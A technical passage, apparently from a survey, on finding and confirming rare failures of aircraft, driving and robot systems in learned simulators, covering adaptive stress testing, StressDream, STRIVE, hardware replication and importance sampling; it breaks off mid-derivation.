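Testers can't see or set the state of many simulators. Lee and colleagues had this problem with aircraft software that came as a compiled program with internal memory. They solved it by controlling the random-number seed at each step. Replaying the same seeds from the same start always produces the same episode, so they could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

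They searched the sequences with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method known from game-playing programs. Each point in the tree stands for the seeds chosen so far, h. From there, the search picks the next seed x with the highest value of

Q(h, x) + c·√(ln N(h) / N(h, x)).

Q(h, x) is the average reward from h onwards in earlier episodes that tried seed x there. N(h) is the number of visits to h, and N(h, x) is the number of times the search tried x there. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly.

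There are far too many seeds to try all of them, so the search adds new ones gradually. With Lee and colleagues' settings, a point has about 25 seeds after 100 visits. When the search reaches a new point, it finishes the episode with random seeds and uses the resulting reward to update the averages along the path. It also keeps a record of the best episode so far, which could easily be one that ended with random seeds.

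A small change to a seed does not generally produce a similar episode, so the search can improve on a near miss only by returning to a promising opening and trying other continuations. The method also requires exact replay. A learned simulator running on a graphics card may need special settings to replay episodes exactly, because the order of calculations can vary between runs and slightly change the results.

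### The ACAS X study

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that monitors nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They counted a near mid-air collision, as defined above, as a failure.

The simulator was partly learned, making this an early example of using a learned simulator to search for rare failures. A statistical model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar recordings from across US airspace generated the starting positions for two-aircraft encounters and how pilots flew when they had no advisory to follow. Engineers wrote the other parts by hand, including noise-free sensors and pilots who always obeyed advisories, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one.

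For each encounter, the search kept the starting positions fixed and varied only the pilots' manoeuvres. It found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Plain random sampling found none in two-aircraft encounters, given the same computing time. The search also found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft, which Lee and colleagues placed on a circle, heading for its centre.

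The 18% figure is the share of encounters in which a deliberate search of 2,000 episodes found at least one near collision, not a failure rate. Lee and colleagues cite a separate evaluation with nearly six million simulated encounters, in which a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000, roughly a thousand times lower.

The individual failures were more informative. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory but before the pilots responded, so an aircraft told to climb began its climb below the other one. In some three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told all three to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, and the teams behind both systems were working on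 it.

Other failures depended heavily on the simulator. In some, a simulated pilot continued with the intended flight, against the advice, during the five-second delay before complying. Lee and colleagues note that real pilots do not normally manoeuvre this way. In others, an aircraft suddenly dived or climbed towards another that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged these cases even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator left out.

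The study also reports a likelihood for each failure, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of the altitude crossings. These are probability densities, which are hard to compare when episodes differ in length. That crossing ended after 36 seconds, and another failure, with a density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, ended after 48. The second density is 12 times the first, but a change of units that lowered the density of every one-second step by 20% would reverse their order, because the second episode has 12 more steps.

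### Comparing two systems

A new version of a system can be safer overall and still fail where the old one did not. In *differential* stress testing, Lee and colleagues run two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one with the system under test and the other with a baseline. The disturbances match until the two systems behave differently, after which each copy draws disturbances based on its own situation. The search's reward rises by the bonus if the tested system fails and falls by the same amount if the baseline fails. The reward also increases with the baseline's distance from failure and includes the summed log-probabilities from both copies.

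This reward does not exactly identify the most likely difference between the systems, because it double-counts disturbances that both copies share. The distance term can also outweigh the log-probabilities, since the baseline may be thousands of feet from failure while the log-probabilities add up to only tens.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each.

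| System that fails | System that avoids the failure | Near collisions among 27,000 paths | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The direction agrees with other studies, which found ACAS X safer overall. But paths from the same encounter can be near copies, and the number of failures found depends on how well the search works for each system. The comparison is more useful for showing where the systems differ. ACAS X tends to advise pilots later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one case, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS prevented the near collision by advising both pilots earlier.

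### A current use at sea

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies AST to a ship's collision-avoidance system. The AST agent steers two other ships by choosing up to five new waypoints for each. It cannot see the full state of the simulation, so its main version uses a neural network with memory of earlier observations.

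Over five training runs, this version caused collisions in an average of 66.8% of 100 traffic situations. The same learning algorithm without memory averaged 65.2% and had a higher collision rate in three of the five runs, so memory made the results more consistent but did not clearly raise the collision rate. Training usually took more than five days per run.

Sitorus and colleagues use a different reward from Lee and colleagues. They penalise abrupt changes of course using a normal distribution that they chose themselves, and they reward the other ships for steering towards an interception. This makes the collisions look smoother, but they are not the most likely ones in real traffic. To find those, the agent would need a model of how ships actually move, such as one learned from recorded voyages.

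Sitorus and colleagues also changed the system under test so that the ship avoided others by turning to port instead of starboard. The collision rate of one trained agent fell from 68% to 19%, but this was weak evidence that the new version was much safer, because the agent had learned to exploit a ship that turned to starboard. After further training against both versions, it caused collisions in 55% of the situations.

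## Steering generative world models toward failures

The input noise of a video model such as Vista has too many entries for Bayesian optimisation, and nobody knows which entries make a pedestrian step off the kerb. Trying noise at random is slow because each 2.5-second clip takes one to two minutes to generate on a data-centre graphics card. But the model is a neural network, so a tester can estimate how a small change to each entry would affect the video and then adjust all the entries at once. StressDream, which Seo and colleagues published in June 2026, searches this way.

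### How StressDream searches

The tester supplies a starting image, a fixed sequence of actions for the car or robot, and a yes-or-no question, such as whether coffee beans have spilled on the table. The search draws ordinary Gaussian noise, generates a video from it and passes the video to a vision-language model, which has to answer in one word. The score is the log-odds of a yes:

S = log P(yes) − log P(no).

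If the probability of a yes rises from 10% to 12%, the answer is still no, but the score rises from −2.2 to −2.0. Like robustness, the score therefore measures progress toward a failure before one appears.

Raising S alone can push the noise out of the typical set, the thin shell where nearly all random draws land, which degrades the video. Seo and colleagues therefore subtract three penalties from S. The first, (‖ε‖ − √D)², grows when the noise vector ε is too long or too short for its D entries. The second penalises entries that have the wrong variance or are correlated with one another, which they check after shuffling the entries and cutting them into blocks. The third penalises uneven energy across spatial frequencies, from coarse patterns to fine ones. Random noise has about the same energy at every frequency, but a search can introduce smooth blotches or fine ripples.

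The hardest part is tracing the score back to the noise. The exact calculation runs backwards through the vision-language model and then through all 50 denoising steps, which is impractical for Vista even with 80 gigabytes of graphics memory. StressDream skips the denoising steps. It calculates how the score depends on the finished video, in the compressed form the model works with, and applies that change directly to the noise. Each update is

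ε ← ε + η(β·∇ᵥS − ∇_ε R),

where v is the compressed video, R is the weighted sum of the penalties, η is the step size and β is a constant that the tester sets.

The approximate gradient treats each noise entry as if it controlled only the matching entry of the video. This is crude but works better than one would expect. Seo and colleagues could calculate both the exact and approximate gradients for Ctrl-World, a smaller video model for robot arms, and only the approximate gradient raised the score. They suspect that the exact gradient fades or accumulates rounding errors over the 50 steps.

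The search returns the highest-scoring video after 10 steps for robot arms or 20 for driving. Twenty steps take about 30 minutes with Vista, so steering every clip of a one-minute drive would take about 12 hours. StressDream finishes steering each clip before starting the next, so it can miss failures that must be set up several clips earlier.

### A car with unreliable steering

To check whether steering produces only failures that could really happen, Seo and colleagues built a toy world with known rules. A car moves at 1 metre per second and receives a steering command every 0.05 seconds. The command's sign flips with probability 0.2, so a left turn becomes a right turn. The car fails if it enters a circle with a radius of 0.25 metres. They trained a small diffusion model on 4,000 random trajectories to generate the next image from the current image and command. A network that estimated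 the car's safety margin replaced the vision-language model, and the exact gradient was feasible to compute.

The test used 5,000 random starting positions and command sequences. Seo and colleagues simulated each one 10,000 times under the true rules and labelled it unsafe if at least one run entered the circle. StressDream identified more of the unsafe sequences than a single random rollout or the best of ten, and seldom reported failures for those labelled safe.

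Without the penalties, it returned many failures that the true rules did not allow. A separate network measured how far the generated images were from the training images.

| Method | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|
| One random rollout | 167.1 |
| StressDream | 171.7 |
| Without the frequency penalty | 172.2 |
| Without the correlation penalty | 187.3 |
| Without the length penalty | 206.1 |
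| Without any penalty | 696.6 |

The length penalty matters most, and the frequency penalty makes almost no difference in this small world. Removing all three penalties worsens the results far more than removing any one, so they partly compensate for each other. Seo and colleagues also tried classifier guidance, which steers the image towards failure during denoising without changing the initial noise. It scored 194.5 and raised many false alarms.

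The labels record only whether failure is possible. A sequence that fails half the time gets the same label as one that fails once in 10,000 runs, and one that fails once in a million would almost certainly be labeled safe.

### Failures of robot arms

Seo and colleagues used six real tasks for Ctrl-World, such as stacking blocks and pouring coffee beans. They trained Ctrl-World further on recordings of 100 to 250 human-operated attempts per task, including failures. They then collected 100 failed attempts and fed the first image and recorded actions from each into the model. People judged whether the generated videos also showed failure. Random generation reproduced 54% of the failures, and StressDream reproduced 94%.

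The paper's text doesn't specify whether the 54% refers to one random video per attempt or to the best of ten, the number StressDream generates. If it refers to one, part of the gain comes from generating ten videos instead of one. The actions were also fixed in advance, so no policy reacted to the steered video. The model had already trained on failures of the same six tasks, so the 94% applies to kinds of failure it had seen in training.

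High recall is also easy to achieve if false alarms are ignored, since a method that turned every video into a failure would have 100% recall. StressDream turned some, but not all, successful attempts into failures. Some of the attempts it turned into failures may have been risky ones that succeeded by luck, but nobody can repeat a real attempt 10,000 times to find out.

Another experiment suggests that at least some of the warnings were justified. Seo and colleagues trained two versions of a robot policy on 40 successful demonstrations per task. For one version, they gave demonstrations that StressDream could turn into failures a tenth of the usual weight. In 20 real trials per task, that version succeeded 71% of the time and the other 39%.

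### Collisions the model could not show

In StressDream, Seo and colleagues steered the driving model Vista towards events such as a pedestrian crossing or a car merging, using 100 recorded scenes. A search can raise the score without changing what happens in the video, so they evaluated the results with a different judge. StressDream produced the requested events more effectively than random sampling with the same number of videos. Removing the penalties made the videos look worse and match the requested event less well. In a small test on five examples of rare events, 20 steps of steering beat the best of 40 random clips.

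The most informative experiment compared the original Vista, which had no training on collisions, with a version trained further on driving recordings that included dashcam footage of crashes. Even with steering, the original scored lower on showing a collision than the retrained version with random noise. In one clip that led up to a crash, the original made the other car disappear, while the retrained version showed the impact.

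Seo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that StressDream stays within what the model can plausibly generate. The result supports that, because if steering could produce a collision in any scene, it should have done so with the original model as well. In other examples, StressDream made beans spill from an open coffee bag but not from a closed one.

The same result is a warning for testers. Anyone who searched the original Vista for crashes would have found few or none, however badly the policy drove, and might have concluded that the policy was safe. More searching would not have helped, because a search can only find kinds of failure that the model can generate.

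The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of training on collisions. The further training also included ordinary driving, which may have improved the model in other ways, and the crash footage for training and testing came from the same collection. An unsuccessful search also doesn't prove that the model cannot generate a failure. With the published settings, 20 updates can move the noise a distance of only about 20, apart from occasional rescaling, while two random draws for Vista are typically about 1,360 apart. StressDream therefore searches only near its starting noise. Repeating the search from many random draws would make a negative result more convincing, but each attempt takes half an hour.

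Seo's thesis, *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models* (2026), separates two kinds of uncertainty. StressDream deals with randomness that the model has learned, such as whether the beans spill. UNISafe deals with gaps in what the model has learned by detecting predictions that fall outside familiar conditions. This could warn a tester not to trust the original Vista near a crash, but it would not make Vista simulate the missing collision.

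### Why typical noise can produce a very unlikely event

A failure that StressDream finds can be very unlikely, even though the penalties keep the noise looking ordinary. In the toy car example, if the model has learned the correct flip rate, about one noise vector in five reverses the steering. A search can pick such a vector ten times in a row. Each vector is typical, and so are the ten together, but the probability of ten consecutive flips is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

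The same can happen within a single clip. Suppose a pedestrian steps out only when one particular entry of Vista's noise exceeds 5, which happens in about one draw in 3.5 million. Setting that entry to 5 lengthens the noise vector by about 0.01, far less than the usual variation in length between random draws, so the penalties would hardly change.

The typical set contains nearly all random draws, including the few that lead to rare events. A failure's probability depends on the share of draws that lead to it, and one steered video provides no information about that share. Adaptive stress testing at least ranks failures by the probability of their disturbances, but StressDream's penalties are about the same for all typical noise.

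As with ACAS X, the share of scenes in which a search finds a crash is not a failure rate. To turn such results into a failure probability, the tester would need to know how likely the search was to reach each noise vector. There is no simple formula for that likelihood, which depends on the starting noise and every update.

### Searching learned traffic models

Testers steered smaller generative models toward failures before they did the same with video models. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, which searches a model that generates vehicle paths. Each vehicle has a latent vector, a short list of random numbers that determines its path for the next six seconds, given the map and its recent motion. The model also gives each latent vector a probability density, which STRIVE uses to judge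 whether the vehicle's behaviour is plausible.

STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and adjusts the latent vectors until another vehicle collides with the car driven by the policy. It can run the planner, the part of the policy that chooses the car's path, but cannot calculate gradients through it. STRIVE therefore gives the planner its own latent vector, fits the resulting path to the planner's actual path, and calculates gradients through this approximation.

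Rempe and colleagues had the same problem as the original Vista. Their training data contained no collisions, so with a strong penalty for unlikely behaviour, vehicles seldom hit the planner. They therefore multiply each vehicle's penalty by 1 − w, where w measures how close it comes to the planner compared with the others. If one car has a w of 0.95, only 5% of its penalty remains. The surrounding traffic stays realistic, but the car that causes the crash can behave in ways that are very unlikely under the model, with almost no penalty.

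This works for a traffic model partly because a collision is simple to represent. Two cars collide when their outlines overlap, and the model can place them on overlapping paths without having seen a crash, whereas a video model also has to generate what the crash looks like. Each vehicle in STRIVE also follows basic equations of vehicle motion, so its path remains physically possible even when its latent vector is improbable.

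Rempe and colleagues first filtered 1,200 recorded sequences down to fewer than 500 that looked promising. STRIVE then modified these scenes, which raised the crash rate of a simple rule-based planner from 1.2% to 27.4%. For 86.8% of these crashes, a second search found a path that would have avoided the collision. The rest are less useful, since even a perfect planner might have crashed. But the second search has an advantage over any real planner, because the other vehicles' future paths are already fixed when it runs. Many of the crashes exposed a basic flaw in the planner, which could not change lanes.

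Later methods try to make the dangerous behaviour more realistic. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, collected about 500 real close calls and supplemented them with about 10,000 simulated ones. They trained a second network to move latent vectors from the region for ordinary driving to the region for close calls. Using the same base traffic model for both methods, they compared theirs with STRIVE:

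| Method | Scenes with a near miss | Vehicles that collide, averaged over scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no steering | 22.9% | 0.7% |
| STRIVE | 30.2% | 7.0% |
| Gong and colleagues | 45.8% | 1.6% |

The comparison favours the newer method because the evaluation treats collisions as errors. STRIVE is designed to cause collisions, while the real close calls contain none. But the comparison still supports Gong and colleagues' explanation that the traffic model's probabilities restrain STRIVE too weakly. Their network generates traffic that is difficult in general, because it does not interact with the policy under test, so the tester still has to find out which scenes that policy fails.

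In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) change only how a scene begins. In about 30% of the initial frames in Waymo's public motion dataset, no other road user is within 10 metres of the car, which leaves little opportunity for a crash. Their diffusion model adds one vehicle with a starting position and a destination, and an ordinary driving policy then controls it. They train the model by reinforcement learning to make scenes more dangerous, with a penalty for departing from the original model.

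Averaged over 12 combinations of driving policies, the share of scenes in which the tested car caused a collision rose from 0.14% to 0.97%. Part of the increase came from requiring the car to travel farther, which alone raised the share to 0.38%. In one combination, picking the most dangerous of about eight random scenes worked as well as the trained generator. The training also did not transfer to new policies, so each one needs its own training. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it resembles what happened at sea when the ship's avoidance rule changed.

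*Adv-BMT* (2025) samples a collision first and then predicts backwards how the vehicles got there, so it does not have to search for a crash. Rules filter out unrealistic motion. A tester who relies on one generator may miss failures that another would find. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) tuned the same planner on scenes from its own generator and from a variant of STRIVE, and found that the two generators exposed different failures.

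None of these searches measures how often its failures would occur. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each dangerous event a trigger, a behaviour and a probability of occurring. For example, a rear-end event might become possible when a driver is within 20 metres of a car that is at least 5 metres per second slower. Sun and colleagues calibrate these probabilities so that the overall accident rate matches real crash records, which lets them estimate a crash rate for the policy under test. But engineers have to define the events in advance, so the estimate leaves out any kind of crash they did not include.

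## Confirming that a simulated failure is real

Some of the simulated failures that a search returns may be *artefact failures*, which occur only because the simulator is wrong. Before changing the policy, engineers need to find out which failures could happen in the real world.

### Why searches collect simulator errors

Suppose a learned simulator covers a million equally likely traffic scenes. The policy fails in 10 of them in reality, and the simulator reproduces all 10 failures. In another 1,000 scenes, the policy crashes only because the simulator makes a mistake, such as making a parked van jump into the lane. The simulator is right in 99.9% of scenes, so a tester who checked 300 at random would probably find no mistakes. But only 10 of the 1,010 simulated failures are real, so a search that found every simulated failure equally easily would return about 100 artefacts for each real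 failure.

Many searches would do worse than that. A real crash might need a cyclist to swerve, which the traffic model gives a probability of one in 100,000, while the van jumps in ordinary traffic. Adaptive stress testing ranks failures higher when their disturbances are more likely, so it would rank the van first. A search based on robustness could also rank the van first, because a van that appears inside the car's outline overlaps the car by metres, whereas an ordinary simulated collision may end at first contact.

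As with a judge's false alarms, the problem gets worse as the policy improves, because a smaller share of the simulated failures are real. If engineers fix 9 of the 10 real failures, only 1 of the remaining 1,001 simulated failures is real.

StressDream returned many simulator artefacts when Seo and colleagues removed its penalties. A policy can also benefit from simulator errors. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a 2026 survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that exploits a modelling artefact.

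### Fresh seeds and small changes to the scene

The easiest check is to run the same scene again with new random numbers, but the tester has to choose which numbers to redraw. If the failure involves a cyclist swerving, redrawing the cyclist's behaviour removes the event under study, so it makes more sense to keep the swerve and redraw the sensor noise or the video model's noise. Even then, a failure that does not recur may be real but rare. If it needs a one-in-10,000 draw, 50 new runs will almost certainly miss it. A low recurrence rate is a reason to investigate other failures first, but it does not prove that this one is an artefact.

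The next check is to change the scene slightly while keeping it valid, for instance by starting the pedestrian 10 centimetres further left. If the failure disappears after every such change, it may come from a glitch specific to the original scene.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, carried out both checks, although they were searching for a simulator's own prediction errors. They argue that adaptive search favours extreme observations, so its findings need independent retesting. They therefore fixed the list of findings before drawing new seeds and did not feed the new results back into the search. In a simulated task where an agent pushes a block towards a goal, the simulator's average error on 16 fresh seeds was 1.311 for 24 selected starting arrangements, compared with 1.186 for the default start. Each error is itself an average over the worst seeds. In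 a separate experiment, they took the eight worst arrangements and changed one coordinate at a time by one grid step. The average error at these neighbouring arrangements was 1.252, compared with 0.546 around randomly chosen arrangements.

The errors in these results all came from the simulator, yet they recurred on new seeds and persisted in neighbouring scenes, so neither check would have caught them. If the training data contain few parked vans, the van may jump on every seed and from every nearby starting position. Fresh seeds and small edits filter out flukes, but finding a systematic error requires evidence from outside the simulator.

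### Carrying a failure to a better simulator

A more accurate simulator can provide evidence that a failure is real, but replaying the same disturbances in it often fails to reproduce the failure. For example, the car may brake a tenth of a second earlier and miss the pedestrian by half a metre, even though it would still have hit a pedestrian walking at a slightly different speed. Searching for failures in the more accurate simulator from the start would avoid this problem but require a lot of computation.

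Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, use the *backward algorithm* instead. Salimans and Chen had devised it to learn a difficult video game from a single demonstration. Here, the demonstration is a failure from the cheap simulator:

1. Run adaptive stress testing in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure, and record the disturbances.
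2. Replay them in the expensive simulator to obtain a sequence of states, whether or not the replay ends in failure.
3. Start new episodes 10 steps before the end of that sequence, and train the stress-testing agent to cause a failure from there.
4. When a batch of episodes contains a failure, move the starting point 4 steps earlier and continue training. Repeat until the agent can cause a failure from the beginning.
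5. If the agent reaches a training limit without causing a failure, move the starting point back anyway. After five such moves in a row, reject the original failure as an artefact.

Each stage is fairly easy because the agent has already learned how to finish the episode. The agent also tries random variations, so it can correct for the half-metre miss. The first episodes last only a few steps, so rejecting many artefacts takes little compute.

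Koren and colleagues tested the method on a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. They made the low-fidelity simulator worse in four ways and counted the steps each method needed in the high-fidelity one.

| Weakness of the cheap simulator | Direct search | Backward algorithm | Backward algorithm, starting with the agent trained in the cheap simulator | Steps in the cheap simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
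| Time steps five times as long | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filter on noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| No laser-based perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

The time saved depends on how much longer a slow step takes than a fast one. In the third row, the best version saves 42,050 slow steps but uses 112,000 fast ones, so it saves time only if a slow step takes at least 2.7 times as long. That was very likely true in a fifth test with DriveSim, Nvidia's detailed driving simulator, where the algorithm found a failure in 4,060 steps over 10 hours, or about 9 seconds per step.

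Starting with the agent from the low-fidelity simulator was faster whenever it worked, but in other trials it found no failure where a fresh agent did. Koren and colleagues therefore advise running the algorithm again with a fresh agent before giving up. In all five tests, the method found a failure in the high-fidelity simulator, so it can carry failures over, but the tests did not measure how often the rejection rule discards a real failure or accepts an artefact.

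The check also depends on the quality of the second simulator. Two learned simulators trained on the same recordings may both make the van jump. A physics-based simulator also has errors, but they are less likely to match those of the learned simulator.

### Staging a failure safely

The final check is a controlled physical test. Many of the failures that matter most are too dangerous to stage, so testers use stand-ins. *HazardArena* (2026) describes tests of a robot arm that use a soft mannequin in place of a baby, an unlit cigarette, and a power strip that is disconnected from the mains and has a low-voltage sensor to detect contact. A supervisor watches each trial with an emergency stop within reach. The scoring has a separate category for trials in which the arm starts a hazardous movement and then stalls, which a count of completed accidents would miss. One limitation of stand-ins is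 that a policy might treat a mannequin differently from a child.

### The Gemini Robotics tests in Veo

In the Veo study of December 2025, Choromanski and colleagues compared a video simulator with more than 1,600 real robot trials. They fine-tuned Veo 2 on robot recordings to generate images from the current scene and a sequence of robot poses. The model generates the robot's four camera views together to keep them consistent.

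They first tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. The tasks had 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. Each simulated episode lasted 8 seconds. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones. But its success rates were lower, so it overestimated how often the policy failed.

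Next, they changed the scenes in ways that were not in the policies' training. An image-editing model altered the overhead view, and a version of Veo generated the other three views to match. The team then built the same scenes with real objects. The four kinds of change were a coloured cloth in the background, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would have the least effect and the unfamiliar object the most.

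The correlation between simulated and real success rates across these four conditions was 0.86, but four pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about one time in seven. The study also reports a ranking error of 0.06. For each condition, this measure takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any condition the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it, then averages these differences. The conditions that the simulator misranked therefore had similar real success rates.

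When Choromanski and colleagues compared five versions of the policy under each kind of change, the correlations were strong for backgrounds and toys. The versions were harder to tell apart on unfamiliar objects because all of them did badly. The videos suggested this was because the policy often reached for a familiar object instead. For example, when it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

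The last part of the study was *red-teaming*, a deliberate search for unsafe behaviour. The team generated pairs of images and requests, and used a language model to keep those with a hazard that could be recognised only from the image and request together. They left out plainly dangerous requests because a filter could block those without running the policy. In one simulated episode, the request was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors on it. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved unsafely in both.

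Choromanski and colleagues do not report how many red-team scenes they simulated, how many showed unsafe behaviour, how many they recreated or whether any failed to reproduce. The two examples show that a video simulator can reveal real hazards, but they give no replication rate. Even if the team recreated only these two scenes, two successes out of two would be compatible with a true replication rate as low as 22%. There is reason to expect some artefacts, because the study also shows a generated video in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another.

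### Track tests of an automated car

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) counted the failures that did not reproduce. Their simulator was a detailed 3D copy of a test track in California, built from laser scans and photographs, so it was not a learned simulator in the sense used here. A car running the open-source driving software Apollo turned right while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. They classed a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

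They simulated 1,294 versions of the scene, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the pause lasted. About 2% were unsafe. They then ran seven of the versions several times each on the track, where a pulley moved a pedestrian dummy in front of the real car.

| Result in simulation | Versions tested | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
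| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track result matched the simulation in 62.5% of the runs predicted to be unsafe and 93.3% of those predicted to be safe. In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce such a strong contrast less than 1% of the time, so the simulator helped to select dangerous tests. The 62.5% replication rate is much less certain because it comes from only eight runs, and its 95% confidence interval extends from about 24% to 91%.

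The results also varied a lot between repetitions. One of the two unsafe versions was unsafe in two of its four runs, so a single test would have had an even chance of missing a real failure. In a version that was safe in simulation, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation arose because a person started the dummy by hand after a countdown, and some because the driving software behaved differently even in repeated simulations of the same case.

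Repeating tests on a track takes a lot of time and labor. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half a day for about 25 runs. The equipment also limited which failures Fremont and colleagues could test. The simulation had produced another group of unsafe cases in which the pedestrian set off late, but these were harder to stage, so they chose both unsafe test cases from the main group.

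An unsafe result on the track can also have a different cause from the simulated one. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo apparently failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another unsafe run of the same version, it detected the dummy but kept switching between yielding and going first. *SC3-Eval* (2026) applies a stricter test to video simulators for robots. It classifies each episode as a success or by the first step the robot failed (following the instruction, lifting the object or placing it), and counts a match only if the simulated and real episodes are in the same category. A policy can have the same success rate in two simulators but fail on different attempts and for different reasons. Small visual inconsistencies can also build up as the policy reacts to them, until the simulated episode ends in a different kind of failure from the real one.

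### Other replication rates

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared how three steering networks drove a real one-sixteenth-scale model car and a simulated version of it. In 285 tests, the camera images had ordinary defects such as blur or noise. The failure was equally severe in both settings in 58% of these tests, worse on the real car in 27%, and worse in simulation in 15%.

Another 36 tests used *adversarial* patterns, which an algorithm had optimised to mislead the networks. Outcomes were equally severe in simulation and on the real car in 56% of these tests, and more severe in simulation in the rest. Of the 32 failures in simulation, 22 also occurred on the real car, but none of the eight for one network did. The paper's explanation is that clean simulated images are easier to attack than noisy real ones. This fits the idea that an optimiser finds weaknesses peculiar to the simulator, although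 these tests all took place on a single small track.

More recent hardware results look higher, but they don't measure the replication rate, which is the share of all simulated failures that also occur on hardware, including those not chosen for demonstration. *RedVLA* (2026) measured the failure rate in a few chosen scenes. It tested two robot policies on real arms after placing a knife on the target object or cups in the arm's path. The policies had succeeded at the ordinary tasks more than 90% of the time, but with the hazards added, they behaved unsafely in more than 80% of trials, with 10 trials per task.

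### Failures the simulator never shows

Testing simulated failures on hardware removes false findings but cannot reveal failures that the simulator missed. In *Mind the Gap!*, 86 of the tests with ordinary image defects ended safely in simulation, but the real car left the road in 25 of them. A tester who took only simulated failures to the track would have missed all 25. Testing the safe cases in which the steering network was most uncertain would have caught 21 of those failures with about half the physical tests. However, this method only helps with conditions that someone has thought to simulate.

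Moving from a simulator that needs little compute to one that needs more has the same limitation. Koren and colleagues warn that some failures in the second simulator may have no close counterpart in the first, and that starting from the first simulator's failures can make these harder to find. They consider this acceptable when the aim is to find an instructive failure, but say it could be a critical flaw when estimating the total failure probability.

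Crash reports can help identify conditions that a simulator or test plan leaves out. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) give the example of a standard braking test that varies the speeds of two cars but never includes roadworks. They used language models to turn US crash reports involving automated vehicles into simulated scenes, some with work zones. But of 1,911 reports with a readable description, they kept only the 235 in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because those movements were easy to reproduce in their simulator, and this excluded every crash in which a vehicle was reversing.

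## Estimating the failure probability with importance sampling and splitting

Importance sampling makes failures more common, as a search does, but the tester knows by how much and can correct the count. Splitting saves a similar amount of work by copying episodes that come close to failure. Both methods estimate p_sim, the failure probability inside the simulator, which includes any failures that are artefacts of the simulator.

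### The importance-sampling estimate

In importance sampling, the tester draws episodes from a proposal distribution q(x) instead of the nominal distribution p(x). Each failure then counts in proportion to its importance weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x). If the proposal makes an episode 1,000 times as likely as it would normally be, a failure in that episode counts as a thousandth of a failure. For n episodes, the estimate is

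(1/n) · [w(x₁)F(x₁) + … + w(x_n)F(x_n)],

where F(x) is 1 if the episode fails and 0 if it does not.

Over many repetitions, the average of this estimate is exactly p_sim. To see why, multiply each episode's contribution by the probability of drawing it and add up the results:

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x) = Σ p(x)F(x) = p_sim.

The proposal q cancels in the expectation, so the estimate is unbiased as long as q gives nonzero probability to every failure that can occur under p. If q excludes some of these failures, the estimate is too low on average because it leaves out their probability.

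An unbiased estimate can still vary widely from one run to the next, and the choice of proposal determines how widely. The best possible proposal is

q*(x) = p(x)F(x)/p_sim,

which produces only failures, each as often relative to the others as under the nominal distribution. Every weight then equals p_sim, so a single episode would give the exact answer. Nobody can use this *zero-variance proposal* directly, because its formula contains the unknown p_sim. But it shows what to aim for: a good proposal makes failures common without changing their relative probabilities much.

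### A Gaussian example

Suppose the only source of chance is one number x from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the policy fails when x exceeds 4.75. The failure probability is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, so plain sampling needs about 10⁸ draws for a relative error of 10%. A tester could instead draw x from a Gaussian of the same width centred at 4.75. About half the draws would then fail, and the weight would be

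w(x) = exp(4.75²/2 − 4.75x).

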